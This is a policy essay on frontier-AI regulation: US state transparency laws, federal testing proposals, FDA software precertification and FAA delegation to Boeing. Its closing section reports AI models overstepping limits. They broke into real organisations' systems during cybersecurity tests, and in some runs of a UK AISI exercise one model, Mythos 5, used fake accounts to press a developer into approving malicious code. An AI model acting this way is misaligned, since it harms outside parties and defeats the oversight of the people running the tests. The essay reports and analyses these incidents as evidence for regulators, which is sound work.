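California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, has been in force since January 2026. It covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards that total, according to the text in AGORA's archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most of the duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those whose combined revenue with their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous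 year.

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. A smaller company's report needs only basic facts, such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, though it doesn't have to hire any.

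A single incident counts as "catastrophic" here only if it contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaped its developer's or user's control. Thousands of separate small frauds committed with a model's help would not count, whatever the total loss.

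Large developers must also publish a framework that explains how they set danger thresholds, reduce risks and decide whether to release a model. SB 53 comes closest to blocking a release by penalising companies that break their own frameworks. If a company has promised not to release a model above some level of danger without certain safeguards, releasing one anyway is a violation. But the company writes the framework itself and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

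Developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days of discovering them. Large developers also send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The office cannot delay a launch, and only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, that is 0.2% of revenue, whereas the EU's maximum is at least 3%. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller one that publishes no report faces no fine under the act.

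### New York's registration

New York's RAISE Act was stricter in its earlier versions. An early draft required outside evaluation, but lawmakers removed the requirement after fierce opposition, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to California's law.

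The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It copies SB 53's thresholds and transparency report almost word for word. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical incident, instead of SB 53's 15 days, and repeat violations can cost $3 million each.

One clause resembles a licensing requirement. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts, but contains nothing about the safety of any model. It lasts two years unless ownership or other details change, so a company could release several models under the same statement. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, which is very little for a company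 of this size.

New York's Department of Financial Services runs the scheme through a new office that can write further rules, which could require developers to send in their frameworks or more information after an incident. China's regulators turned a filing into something like a licence by withholding acceptance. New York's office might try the same, since it prescribes the form of the statement, but it would have a weaker case because the act describes a disclosure and gives the office no grounds for judging a model.

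The act also exempts academic research at New York's accredited universities and, by name, the Empire AI consortium, a state-backed group that provides computing power for research. These exemptions depend on who the developer is, but the text doesn't tie them to a record of safe models. The state more likely wanted to protect public research.

Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reported in November that companies could now register. A week later, New York Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

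### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois was the third state to pass such a law. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its main new requirement, an annual audit by an independent third party, begins a year later.

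| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, audits from 2028 |
| Report on each new model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Statement on file with the state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

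Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a shift from transparency to verification. The auditor will check whether a company obeyed the law, which includes following its own framework, and the company must publish a redacted version of the audit report, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks, increasing transparency*. The audit should catch a developer that skipped a test it had promised, but it won't catch one whose framework never promised a good test. Because the audit is annual, a model may have been public for months before the auditor looks at how the company assessed it.

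### Documentation of training data

California's AB 2013, a 2024 law, requires developers to post documentation about training data on their websites before making a generative system, or a substantial modification to one, available to Californians (CalMatters, 2025). The documentation must include where the datasets came from, roughly how large they are, and whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information. The law has no revenue or computing-power threshold, so it applies to small developers that SB 53 does not cover. Its exemptions depend on a system's purpose, such as security, the operation of aircraft or national defence.

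This documentation, like the EU's summary, is more useful to a novelist checking whether a developer trained on books than to someone worried that a model could explain how to make a pathogen.

### Why these laws are not approval regimes

A developer can release a model as soon as it has published its report, even if every official who reads the report objects. The state can act later if the report is missing or misleading, or if the company broke its own rules, but these laws give it no power to act on the grounds that the model is too dangerous.

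California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have prohibited the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, according to the California State Assembly. It would not have required developers to get a permit before release. Developers would have first judged for themselves whether a risk was unreasonable, though a court could later have disagreed.

CSIS, a Washington think tank, concludes that the most demanding state proposals have failed, while those close to existing industry practice have become law. This can be read as success or as regulatory capture. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Mandatory transparency also makes voluntary promises enforceable, which matters when a company is under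 pressure to drop them. But a law that requires roughly what the leading companies already did changes little when they release a model, and will have the greatest effect on a large developer that had published nothing.

### Mandatory federal testing: the Hawley–Blumenthal bill

The clearest American proposal for compulsory testing is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025 by Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal. It would create a programme in the Department of Energy to test models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The department runs the national nuclear weapons laboratories and has experience with classified work. Testers would use red teams and jailbreaks at least as strong as those they expect in the real world, and look for signs that a model could escape control or help an adversary build weapons.

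Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data, weights and details of how they trained the model. Nobody could deploy a covered model without meeting these duties. The minimum fine would be $1 million for each day of violation, so a company that released a model without taking part and left it up for 30 days would owe at least $30 million. In California, the same company might owe $1 million for a missing report.

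A developer that refuses to take part cannot release its model under the bill, but the bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that cooperated fully and got a terrible result would apparently have met its obligations. The sponsors left the harder decision for later by telling the department to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within about a year. The bill would guarantee that the government sees the evidence, which the voluntary framework of June 2026 cannot do, but it would not yet create a regulator that can reject a model.

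Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers act first. In 2026, attention moved to other proposals. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, in June. According to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the draft includes incident reporting and implies about $100 million a year for CAISI. Khan also describes a plan by Anthropic that would let the government block or reverse deployments that fail a test, which goes further than Hawley and Blumenthal's proposal. Anthropic put the plan forward two days before the government took the company's newest models off the market.

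### OpenAI's plan: a compulsory test that cannot block

OpenAI published its own proposal, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, on 2 June 2026, the day President Trump signed the executive order. The company asks Congress to turn the common core of the three state laws into a federal law, including Illinois's annual audit. It calls this "reverse federalism". The federal law would then override state laws on the same risks. Khan's paper of the same title, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, critiques the proposal.

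OpenAI also proposed making CAISI a permanent body with its own funding, faster hiring and access to classified computers. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) noted that the White House had preferred the National Security Agency. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would need its evaluation before public release. Later versions would need a new evaluation only above certain thresholds. As with the EU's relief for similar models, this would depend on how much the model had changed, not on the developer's record.

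CAISI could recommend safeguards but not stop a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Khan objects mainly to that last rule. If four companies submit models in the same month and CAISI can handle only two, the other two are released untested, so the review is weakest when there is most to review. She suggests a limited extension as the default instead. OpenAI's rule does have some merit, since an agency that faces no consequences for being late can block a product by doing nothing. India's 2024 letter, which set no deadline, would have allowed that. An extension of, say, two weeks, after which the model may be released, would largely solve both problems.

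Congress could cancel the state laws in a day, but methods for evaluating loss of control, or AI that speeds up AI research, do not exist yet and may take years to develop. Khan warns of a period when the state laws are gone and the federal system doesn't work. A bill could avoid this by delaying the override of state laws until CAISI is ready. OpenAI says responsibilities should arrive in phases, but it ties the override to having the "comprehensive federal framework in place" and doesn't define when that condition is met.

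The test would still have some force without a veto. A company that ignored a public warning from CAISI would look very bad in court after an accident, and OpenAI wants federal agencies to stop using models that have not had a recognised safety evaluation. This offers little protection against the worst risks, as Khan points out, because a lawsuit does not undo a catastrophe.

### A certificate that protects in court

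California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, proposed that private bodies certify AI models and applications. A developer sued over an injury or property damage could use the certificate in its defence. Certification would be voluntary, but a company that released a model without it would not have this defence.

In the bill's 2025 form, the state's Attorney General would choose the certifiers, called multistakeholder regulatory organisations, for renewable three-year terms. Each applicant would submit a plan for auditing developers and reducing risks such as cyberattacks, help with weapons and models that act on their own. The plan would also have to specify how long a certificate lasts and how large an update would require a new one. The audit would examine whether the developer followed best practice in preventing harm, before and after release.

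A certifier would withdraw the certificate from a model that no longer met its requirements. The Attorney General could dismiss a certifier that ignored its own plan, lost its independence from the industry, used outdated methods or certified a model that then caused serious harm.

One objection is that developers would shop around for a lenient certifier. Certifiers depend on developers' fees, and the easiest way to win customers is to be quick and undemanding. Credit-rating agencies had the same incentive before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that issued mortgage securities paid for the ratings. The problem may be worse in AI in one respect, because there are so few customers. Khan counts only about five frontier developers in the US, so a certifier that earned equal fees from all five would lose a fifth of its income if it offended one and lost its business.

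Supporters can reply that leniency is bad business in the long run. A certificate is worth buying only while the Attorney General and the courts take it seriously, and a certifier that loses its designation loses its business. This works where failures are frequent enough to expose a careless certifier. Catastrophic failures are rare, so a lenient body could collect fees for years before anything went wrong. Khan mentions rotation and independent selection as standard remedies for the similar problem with auditors. She also suggests that, with so few developers, the government could do the assessments itself. Either approach would weaken the competition that was supposed to make private certifiers better than a state agency.

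The certificate's value also depends on how courts treat it. If it ends the case, an injured person gets no compensation even when the certifier was wrong, but if it only counts as evidence of care, the developer has less reason to pay for it. OpenAI's proposal rejects "blanket safe harbors", and both SB 53 and the RAISE Act state that their duties add to those in other laws.

The legislature did not pass SB 813 in 2025. The bill's certificate would have rewarded a developer partly for its working practices, which brings it closer to a trusted-developer exemption than anything in the three state laws. But it would have reduced the developer's liability after release, and there was no compulsory state review for it to shorten. A certificate for one model would also not have automatically covered the next.

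### Is a licence for a model a licence to speak?

Any US requirement that developers get approval before releasing a model would face a First Amendment challenge. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are rules that block speech before it occurs. Requiring permission to publish a model, which is software that writes text, resembles requiring permission to publish a book.

Opponents would cite *Bernstein v. US Department of State*, a case from the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government said he needed an export licence. A district court held that software could be speech. Mark and Scher explain that the reasoning did not extend to object code, the form of a program that only instructs a machine, and that the case does not bind other courts. They infer that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind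 a model but not its weights, which no human reads. It probably also protects the text people produce with a model, as it does text written with a word processor. So even if the weights are not speech, banning the model might still burden its users' speech.

Mark and Scher argue that approval could still survive as an "administrative" prior restraint. The Supreme Court has never banned every licence that affects expression. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), it struck down a state's film-censorship system but said that an acceptable one would have to decide within a short, fixed time, allow quick review by a court, and require the censor to justify a refusal. An AI regulator could meet the first two conditions with a deadline and fast appeals.

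The third condition is harder to meet, because *Freedman* requires the government to show that a product is unsafe, while the aviation and medicine regimes that Mark and Scher take as models require the company to show that it is safe. When an AI system is new, there is little evidence either way, so who bears the burden of proof could decide most cases.

The Supreme Court is less strict about permits that have nothing to do with what people say, such as those for large events in a park. Whether a required review of AI models is constitutional may therefore depend largely on what it tests. Testing whether a model can break into a server concerns what the software does. A test of whether it will explain how to culture a pathogen is closer to regulating content, although a court might accept the danger as sufficient justification. Courts would almost certainly strike down a test of political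 bias, so the core of China's review could not be copied in the United States.

Turner Loesel of the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, does not find the legal limits reassuring enough. He argues in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) that when a company needs a government's approval to earn revenue, the government can extract concessions that no statute mentions. It might begin by asking for safeguards against cyberweapons and end by asking why a model disagrees with federal policy. A developer waiting for approval would have good reason to give in quietly, and without a lawsuit no court could apply *Freedman*.

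This objection to approval is serious, but it also applies to informal review. A statute can at least limit the regulator to named dangers and require it to publish its reasons for a refusal. OpenAI's plan avoids much of the constitutional problem because CAISI could not refuse a release. The state laws avoid it because they do not restrain releases, although companies could still object to being forced to publish information.

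## Certifying the maker instead of the product: medical software and aircraft

California's SB 813 would have based a certificate partly on how a developer works. Two US agencies have taken this idea much further. From 2017 to 2022 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, tested a program in which software companies with excellent working practices would get shorter reviews of their products, or none. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees do part of its certification work, as Boeing's did for the 737 MAX.

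Medical software and aircraft are the fullest trials of the idea behind a trusted-developer exemption, though neither case matches such an exemption exactly. The FDA never gave any company the relief it had planned. The FAA lets Boeing staff do some of the certifying, but doesn't excuse Boeing from certification.

The analogy with generative AI is weak in several places. A medical device has a stated purpose, such as finding strokes in brain scans, so a reviewer can test it on a representative sample of the cases it will be used on. People use a chatbot for almost anything. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026) reports that the FDA's device centre doubts that its usual tests suit generative products, because the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large".

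Boeing builds dozens of nearly identical 737s a month, and much of the FAA's work is checking that each one matches the approved design. An AI company, by contrast, can copy a finished model perfectly at almost no cost, so nearly all the risk lies in the design, and each new design differs from the last. Both agencies also had an existing compulsory review that they could lighten, whereas the US government has no compulsory review for AI models.

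### Nine companies and five principles

The FDA began its precertification pilot in July 2017. Congress wrote the framework for medical devices in 1976 for hardware, which makers change every few months or years. Software developers change their products every few weeks or months, and a new review for each significant change can delay fixes as well as improvements.

More than 100 companies showed interest, and the FDA chose nine: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. It wanted both large and small companies with different kinds of product, and it considered their records of quality. It stopped at nine because US agencies need approval from the White House budget office before asking ten or more people or companies the same questions.

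The plan appeared in the FDA's *Software Precertification Program* (2019). A company would have to demonstrate excellence in five areas:

- product quality
- patient safety
- clinical responsibility, which includes sound medical evaluation and clear labels
- cybersecurity
- a "proactive culture", meaning that the company looks for problems and learns from its users

Appraisers would spend two to five days with the company. They would talk to its engineers and medical staff, follow sample products through development, and look at the figures managers use to track performance, most of which the company would choose itself. In one of the FDA's examples, a company tracks how quickly it brings changes to market and whether users' comments on new features are positive or negative. These figures are more useful for judging the business than the safety of its products, since users can like a feature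 that gives them bad medical advice.

The company would also decide which part of its business the FDA appraised. That makes sense for Samsung, since the FDA would learn little about its health apps from its television factories. But it would let a company put forward its best department.

### How an appraisal would shorten review

A company that passed would get one of two levels of precertification. Level 1 was for companies with good processes but little or no history of delivering products, and Level 2 was for those with a proven track record. The amount of review would then depend on both the level and the product's risk, as in this table, where the examples are invented:

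| Risk type | Example | First version | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IV, the highest | Software that diagnoses strokes | Shorter review | Shorter review |
| III | Software that diagnoses a serious but curable eye disease | Shorter review | Level 1: shorter review. Level 2: none |
| II | Software that picks out early signs of that disease | Level 1: shorter review. Level 2: none | None |
| I | An app that lists treatments for a mild rash | None | None |

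Minor changes would need no review at either level. The shorter review would leave out most of the paperwork on how the company develops software, since the appraisers had already looked into that, and focus on the product's clinical evidence, hazards and security.

Level 2 would have been a full trusted-developer exemption. If two companies released identical software for detecting eye disease, only the one with the better record could have skipped review. Level 1 was based more on a company's potential than on its record, because a company that had never sold a medical device could qualify.

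A precertified company could also have needed a new appraisal after recurring harm to patients, a merger, a major reorganisation or a move into a new field of medicine. Such changes are common. Google completed its purchase of Fitbit in 2021, during the pilot, and Pear Therapeutics filed for bankruptcy in 2023, less than a year after the pilot ended.

### What the pilot tested

The FDA began with applications it had already decided. Staff wrote a mock appraisal of the company, took the product-specific parts from the original application, and gave both to experienced reviewers. According to the FDA's mid-2019 update, the reviewers generally reported that they could have reached a decision. This showed that the shorter package contained enough for a decision, but not that the decision would be right. The mock appraisal was also a composite based on site visits and public comments, so the exercise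 could not test whether a real appraisal would identify a careless company.

Appraisals of real companies followed, each taking three or four days and involving at least five kinds of expert, in software, medicine, product review, compliance and business. For some products, the FDA also compared its normal review with a mock version of the shorter one. The results were less encouraging. The FDA's *Developing the Software Precertification Program* (2020) reported that reviewers still needed the documents connecting a product's clinical evidence with its intended use. There was also no consistent answer to how much of the remaining software paperwork they could do without.

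Every product in the pilot also went through the ordinary review, and the FDA precertified no companies. That protected patients, but it meant the pilot could not show whether trusted companies' products would have been safe without that review. Economists can compare drugs that regulators approved quickly with drugs that took longer, but no product in the pilot skipped the ordinary review, so there was no similar comparison to make.

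### Why the FDA stopped

The FDA closed the pilot in September 2022 and concluded that it could not run the programme under existing law. RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* mentions an expert who had warned the agency of this early on and felt vindicated.

According to the FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), the agency could formally test its approach only through "De Novo" classification, a route for new types of device. A De Novo decision sets rules for a whole type, and any company can follow them if its product is similar enough. The FDA therefore could not limit the relief to the companies it had appraised. It also could not make those companies provide more information than existing law required. They volunteered a good deal, but in such different forms that the FDA struggled to compare them.

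Other problems had little to do with the law. The FDA had not fixed its criteria in advance because it wanted to keep the appraisals flexible, and the results were too vague to support decisions. It eventually collected 250 performance measures in nine categories, such as complaints, defects and security. Reviewers could work with a simple statement that a company was precertified, or with a full report on the appraisal. A mid-length summary raised more questions than it answered, especially for reviewers who had not seen an appraisal.

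The FDA's most important finding for AI was that knowing a company well was no substitute for checking the clinical performance and cybersecurity of each moderate-risk product. Such checks were especially valuable for risky or novel products. The FDA had not identified any class of low-risk products for which appraising the company would be enough. A new law could have solved the problem with De Novo decisions, but it would not have changed these findings.

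The FDA still thought appraisals could reduce the number of individual reviews and let reviewers concentrate on what is specific to a product. *Digital Health Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program*, the agency's closing page on the pilot, says that a new approach would require legislation.

### Approving changes in advance

Congress did give the FDA a narrower tool in December 2022, the predetermined change control plan. In the plan, a manufacturer lists the changes it expects to make to a device and explains how it will test them. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can later make the listed changes without a new application, as long as the device stays safe and effective, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

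The FDA's current guidance for AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that a plan have three parts: a description of the changes, the method for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects. The manufacturer has to carry out each change as the plan describes, according to Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. Healthcare Dive reported in December 2024, when an earlier version of the guidance came out, that if the FDA finds a plan inadequate, the manufacturer can withdraw it and still get the device authorised.

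Suppose a company sells software that looks for strokes in brain scans. Its plan allows two changes, retraining on scans from more hospitals and support for another make of scanner. Before releasing either, the company must test the new version on 1,000 scans that it has not used in training, of which 400 show a stroke. The software must find at least 368 of the strokes (92%) and raise a false alarm on no more than 72 of the 600 other scans (12%). The company then works on three changes, with these invented results:

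| Change | Strokes found | False alarms | What the company may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on scans from 20 more hospitals | 376 of 400 | 60 of 600 | Release it and update the label |
| Support for another make of scanner | 380 of 400 | 90 of 600 | Keep working on it, because it raises too many false alarms |
| Detection of brain tumours | Not tested | Not tested | Apply to the FDA, because the plan does not include it |

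The plan depends on its test, which a company can pass by luck if it keeps trying, as with China's tests of chatbot answers. If it tried five versions that each actually find 90% of strokes, and their results were independent, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one reached the required 92% in the test. A careful reviewer would therefore ask the company to limit its attempts or use fresh scans each time. The FDA can ask for this before any of the changes exist, which is the procedure's main strength.

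Any manufacturer can propose a plan, whatever its record, and permission covers particular changes to a particular device, so the relief applies to the product rather than the manufacturer. Unlike the EU's relief for "similarly safe or safer" models, this relief requires the regulator's agreement beforehand.

The FDA has also drafted a version of the guidance for medical devices in general. Finalising it was among the device centre's priorities for 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*.

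### Generative AI in medical devices

A change control plan works best when the manufacturer controls the changes. But many generative products run on another company's foundation model, a large general-purpose model that companies build products on. If a hospital buys a tool that drafts diagnoses and the developer of the underlying model updates that model, the tool may behave differently even though its manufacturer changed nothing.

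On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper with 26 questions asking the public how it should regulate such products. As Lenz points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), the paper is not guidance and creates no new duties. The FDA is considering a range of requirements for changes to a product, from internal documentation by the manufacturer to prior authorisation by the agency. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), these changes include updates by the foundation model's developer, and the paper names change control plans as one possible tool. A manufacturer could hardly describe someone else's future updates in a plan, but it could promise to stay on one version of the model until it had tested the next, if the developer kept the old version available.

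The FDA also suggests that developers of foundation models could voluntarily file confidential information about them with the agency. Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026) compares this to a maker of gel capsules that gives its recipe to the FDA but not to the drug companies that use the capsules. One file would help reviewers of many devices. However, it is much easier to predict how a capsule will behave from its recipe than to predict a model's answers from a description of its training.

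The paper therefore also asks about a "competency-based" approach to evaluation before release and about monitoring afterwards. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* notes that manufacturers might have to watch the foundation model as well as their own product for declining performance and false statements. The comment period ended on 19 October, and the FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

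### Boeing staff who represent the FAA

The FAA issues a type certificate to approve an aircraft's design and an airworthiness certificate to confirm that an individual aircraft is safe to operate. It can authorise a company to do some of this work on its behalf. At Boeing, members of a separate unit represent the FAA and check designs, tests and finished aircraft against its rules, but Boeing pays them.

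The FAA has good reasons to delegate. A new airliner requires thousands of technical judgements, and the engineers who know it best work for the manufacturer. The FAA would need a huge staff to repeat all their work. Delegation is supposed to let the FAA's own experts concentrate on the new and dangerous parts of a design, but for that the FAA has to know which parts those are.

### What the inquiries found

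A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people (ch-aviation, *US FAA allows Boeing to certify B737 MAX, B787 aircraft*, 2026) and led to several official inquiries.

Both crashes involved MCAS, flight-control software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing had added it because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and on both flights that sensor gave false readings.

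In 2016, late in development, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful. The software could move the horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, instead of 0.6, and could act at low speeds. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing told the FAA's flight-test staff about the change but did not send the agency's certification engineers documents describing it. Meanwhile the FAA was delegating more of the certification plans to Boeing, from about a third at the start of the project to 79 of 91 by November 2016. The FAA often delegates more as it becomes comfortable with a design, but in this case key engineers said they had not known how far the design had changed.

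A panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities reached a similar conclusion in October 2019. It found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge whether Boeing's delegated work on it was adequate.

In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and considered the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA learned of this, but a House transportation committee investigation found no evidence that anyone told the agency. In 2013, one of these employees agreed to a plan not to describe MCAS to outsiders as a new function. Boeing staff had worried that a new function would require more certification work and pilot training.

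Some inquiries blamed delegation, but a committee appointed by the transportation secretary defended it as effective. The committee reported in January 2020 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. Flying had also become much safer over the decades in which the FAA used delegation. These points are compatible with the other inquiries' findings. If everyone followed the process and the FAA still did not understand MCAS, the process needed to change.

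### The reform law of 2020

Congress changed aircraft certification in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers of airliners must now tell the FAA about systems that can alter the flight path without a pilot's command, such as MCAS. The FAA may not delegate work on a critical design feature until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

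The law also requires the FAA to approve the company representatives chosen at airliner manufacturers and to assign its own experts to advise them. Managers who put undue pressure on these representatives face civil penalties. Congress kept delegation but limited what the FAA may delegate and to whom.

### How Boeing lost authority and regained it

After the crashes, the FAA took back from Boeing the job of issuing airworthiness certificates, the last step of production, for the 737 MAX in 2019. It did the same for the 787 in 2022 because of production quality problems. Boeing's delegated unit kept other functions, and in May 2025 the FAA renewed the unit's authorisation for three years.

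The FAA's control of the last step did not guarantee quality. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because Boeing had not reinstalled four bolts during repairs at its factory. The FAA was then issuing all the airworthiness certificates for the MAX, but an inspector at the end of the line could not see that the bolts were missing because the finished cabin wall hid that area.

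Boeing regained part of its authority to issue certificates on 29 September 2025, when it and the FAA began issuing them for some aircraft in alternating weeks (FAA, 2025). The next month, the FAA also let Boeing build more 737s. FAA inspectors stayed in the factories, even through a government shutdown (Fortune, 2025). On 20 July 2026, Boeing regained full authority to issue certificates for new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. The FAA (2026) explained that over eight months it had seen "comparable" production quality whether Boeing or the FAA issued the certificates.

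The alternating weeks were a sensible experiment because the FAA could compare similar aircraft from the same factories under both arrangements. But Boeing knew the schedule and knew that its authority depended on the outcome, so the result shows how the company behaves when closely watched. The FAA's announcement also gives no figures, and outsiders cannot tell how large a difference the agency would still have considered comparable.

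The decision applies only to individual aircraft, as Airways stresses, and does not let Boeing certify the designs of the 737 MAX or 787. It is therefore weak support for trusting an AI developer with its next model. Boeing showed that it could reliably build copies of an approved design, but MCAS was part of a design that the FAA had approved without understanding it.

### What trust depended on

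The regulator needs enough capacity to audit the work it delegates. According to the international panel, about 45 FAA employees oversaw roughly 1,500 Boeing staff with delegated duties. At about 33 Boeing staff per FAA employee, the agency had to rely on Boeing to point out what mattered. The FDA's appraisals were even lighter. A visit lasted less than a week and was explicitly "not intended to serve as an audit". An AI regulator could adapt the FAA's alternating weeks by fully testing some of a trusted developer's models, chosen at random and without warning. With only a few releases a year, though, the regulator would learn slowly.

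Access to data matters even more, because an auditor cannot investigate a problem it does not know about. Boeing admitted in a 2021 agreement with prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, though a jury later acquitted one of them of fraud. The companies working with the FDA cooperated, but the agency depended on their goodwill. In both cases, the regulator could learn some things about a product only if the company chose to share them. A trusted-developer exemption for AI would need to legally require developers to report bad test results and late changes to a model, with penalties for omitting them.

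Employees who work for the regulator and the company at once need protection from their managers. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who answered said they had felt undue pressure. Boeing later reorganised the unit, but an expert panel set up under the 2020 law found in 2024 that managers could still retaliate through pay and furloughs. The FDA hoped eventually to accredit outside appraisers, much as SB 813 would have used private certifiers. Using outsiders removes direct pressure from an employer, but they may still fear losing a client.

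The regulator must also be able to withdraw its trust and do the work itself. The FAA could take over issuing certificates from Boeing in 2019 because it had inspectors who could do it. Without them, it would have had to stop deliveries or leave Boeing in charge. It also returned the authority in steps, so that it could compare results before returning all of it. An AI regulator that had given up its own testing staff to rely on trusted developers would find it hard to take over the work or to compare results while handing it back. Revoking a developer's status would also achieve less, because it would stop the next release but not retrieve a model whose weights are already public.

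## Whether a developer's record predicts its next model

A trusted-developer exemption for AI would assume that a company with a record of good conduct will probably make its next model safe, so officials can test that model less or allow its release sooner.

A developer's record is some evidence about its next model, because a company tends to reuse its staff, training methods and safeguards, and one that has caught its own mistakes before is more likely to catch the next one. But a company that tells officials the truth and follows its own procedures doesn't necessarily produce a model that behaves well when people use it. An honest company can report only what it knows, and it may know little about a model that it finished training last month.

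### Honest companies can miss things

Anthropic's disclosures in 2026 are a good example of the difference for regulators. In July the company disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff came across those transcripts in August while gathering material for the independent evaluation group METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

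A regulator should give Anthropic credit for searching so widely and publishing what it found. But the January incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic discovered the earlier incidents only because trouble at OpenAI prompted it to look. He asks whether the company would notice if a model went badly wrong.

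Anthropic's long cooperation with government testers did not prevent its model Mythos 5 from affecting real people and organisations during a hacking exercise run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The model took such actions outside the exercise in nine of the 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case it used fake accounts to press a developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

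Procedures can also fail without anyone lying. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping people build biological weapons. In August it disclosed that the filters had not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An official who had exempted Anthropic from inspection because of its reputation for care could not have discovered this sooner.

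It is also hard to agree on what a company's record is. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares two lists covering roughly the same year. The critic Nathan Calvin listed Anthropic's abandoned commitment to pause development unilaterally, and a letter to Congress, later walked back, that blamed the break-ins on a misconfiguration. Chief executive Dario Amodei replied with the company's support for California's SB 53, its strict safeguards against biological weapons and its delay of Mythos. A regulator could use these lists to justify either a good or a bad grade. Few of the items indicate how the next model will behave.

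### Models from the same developer

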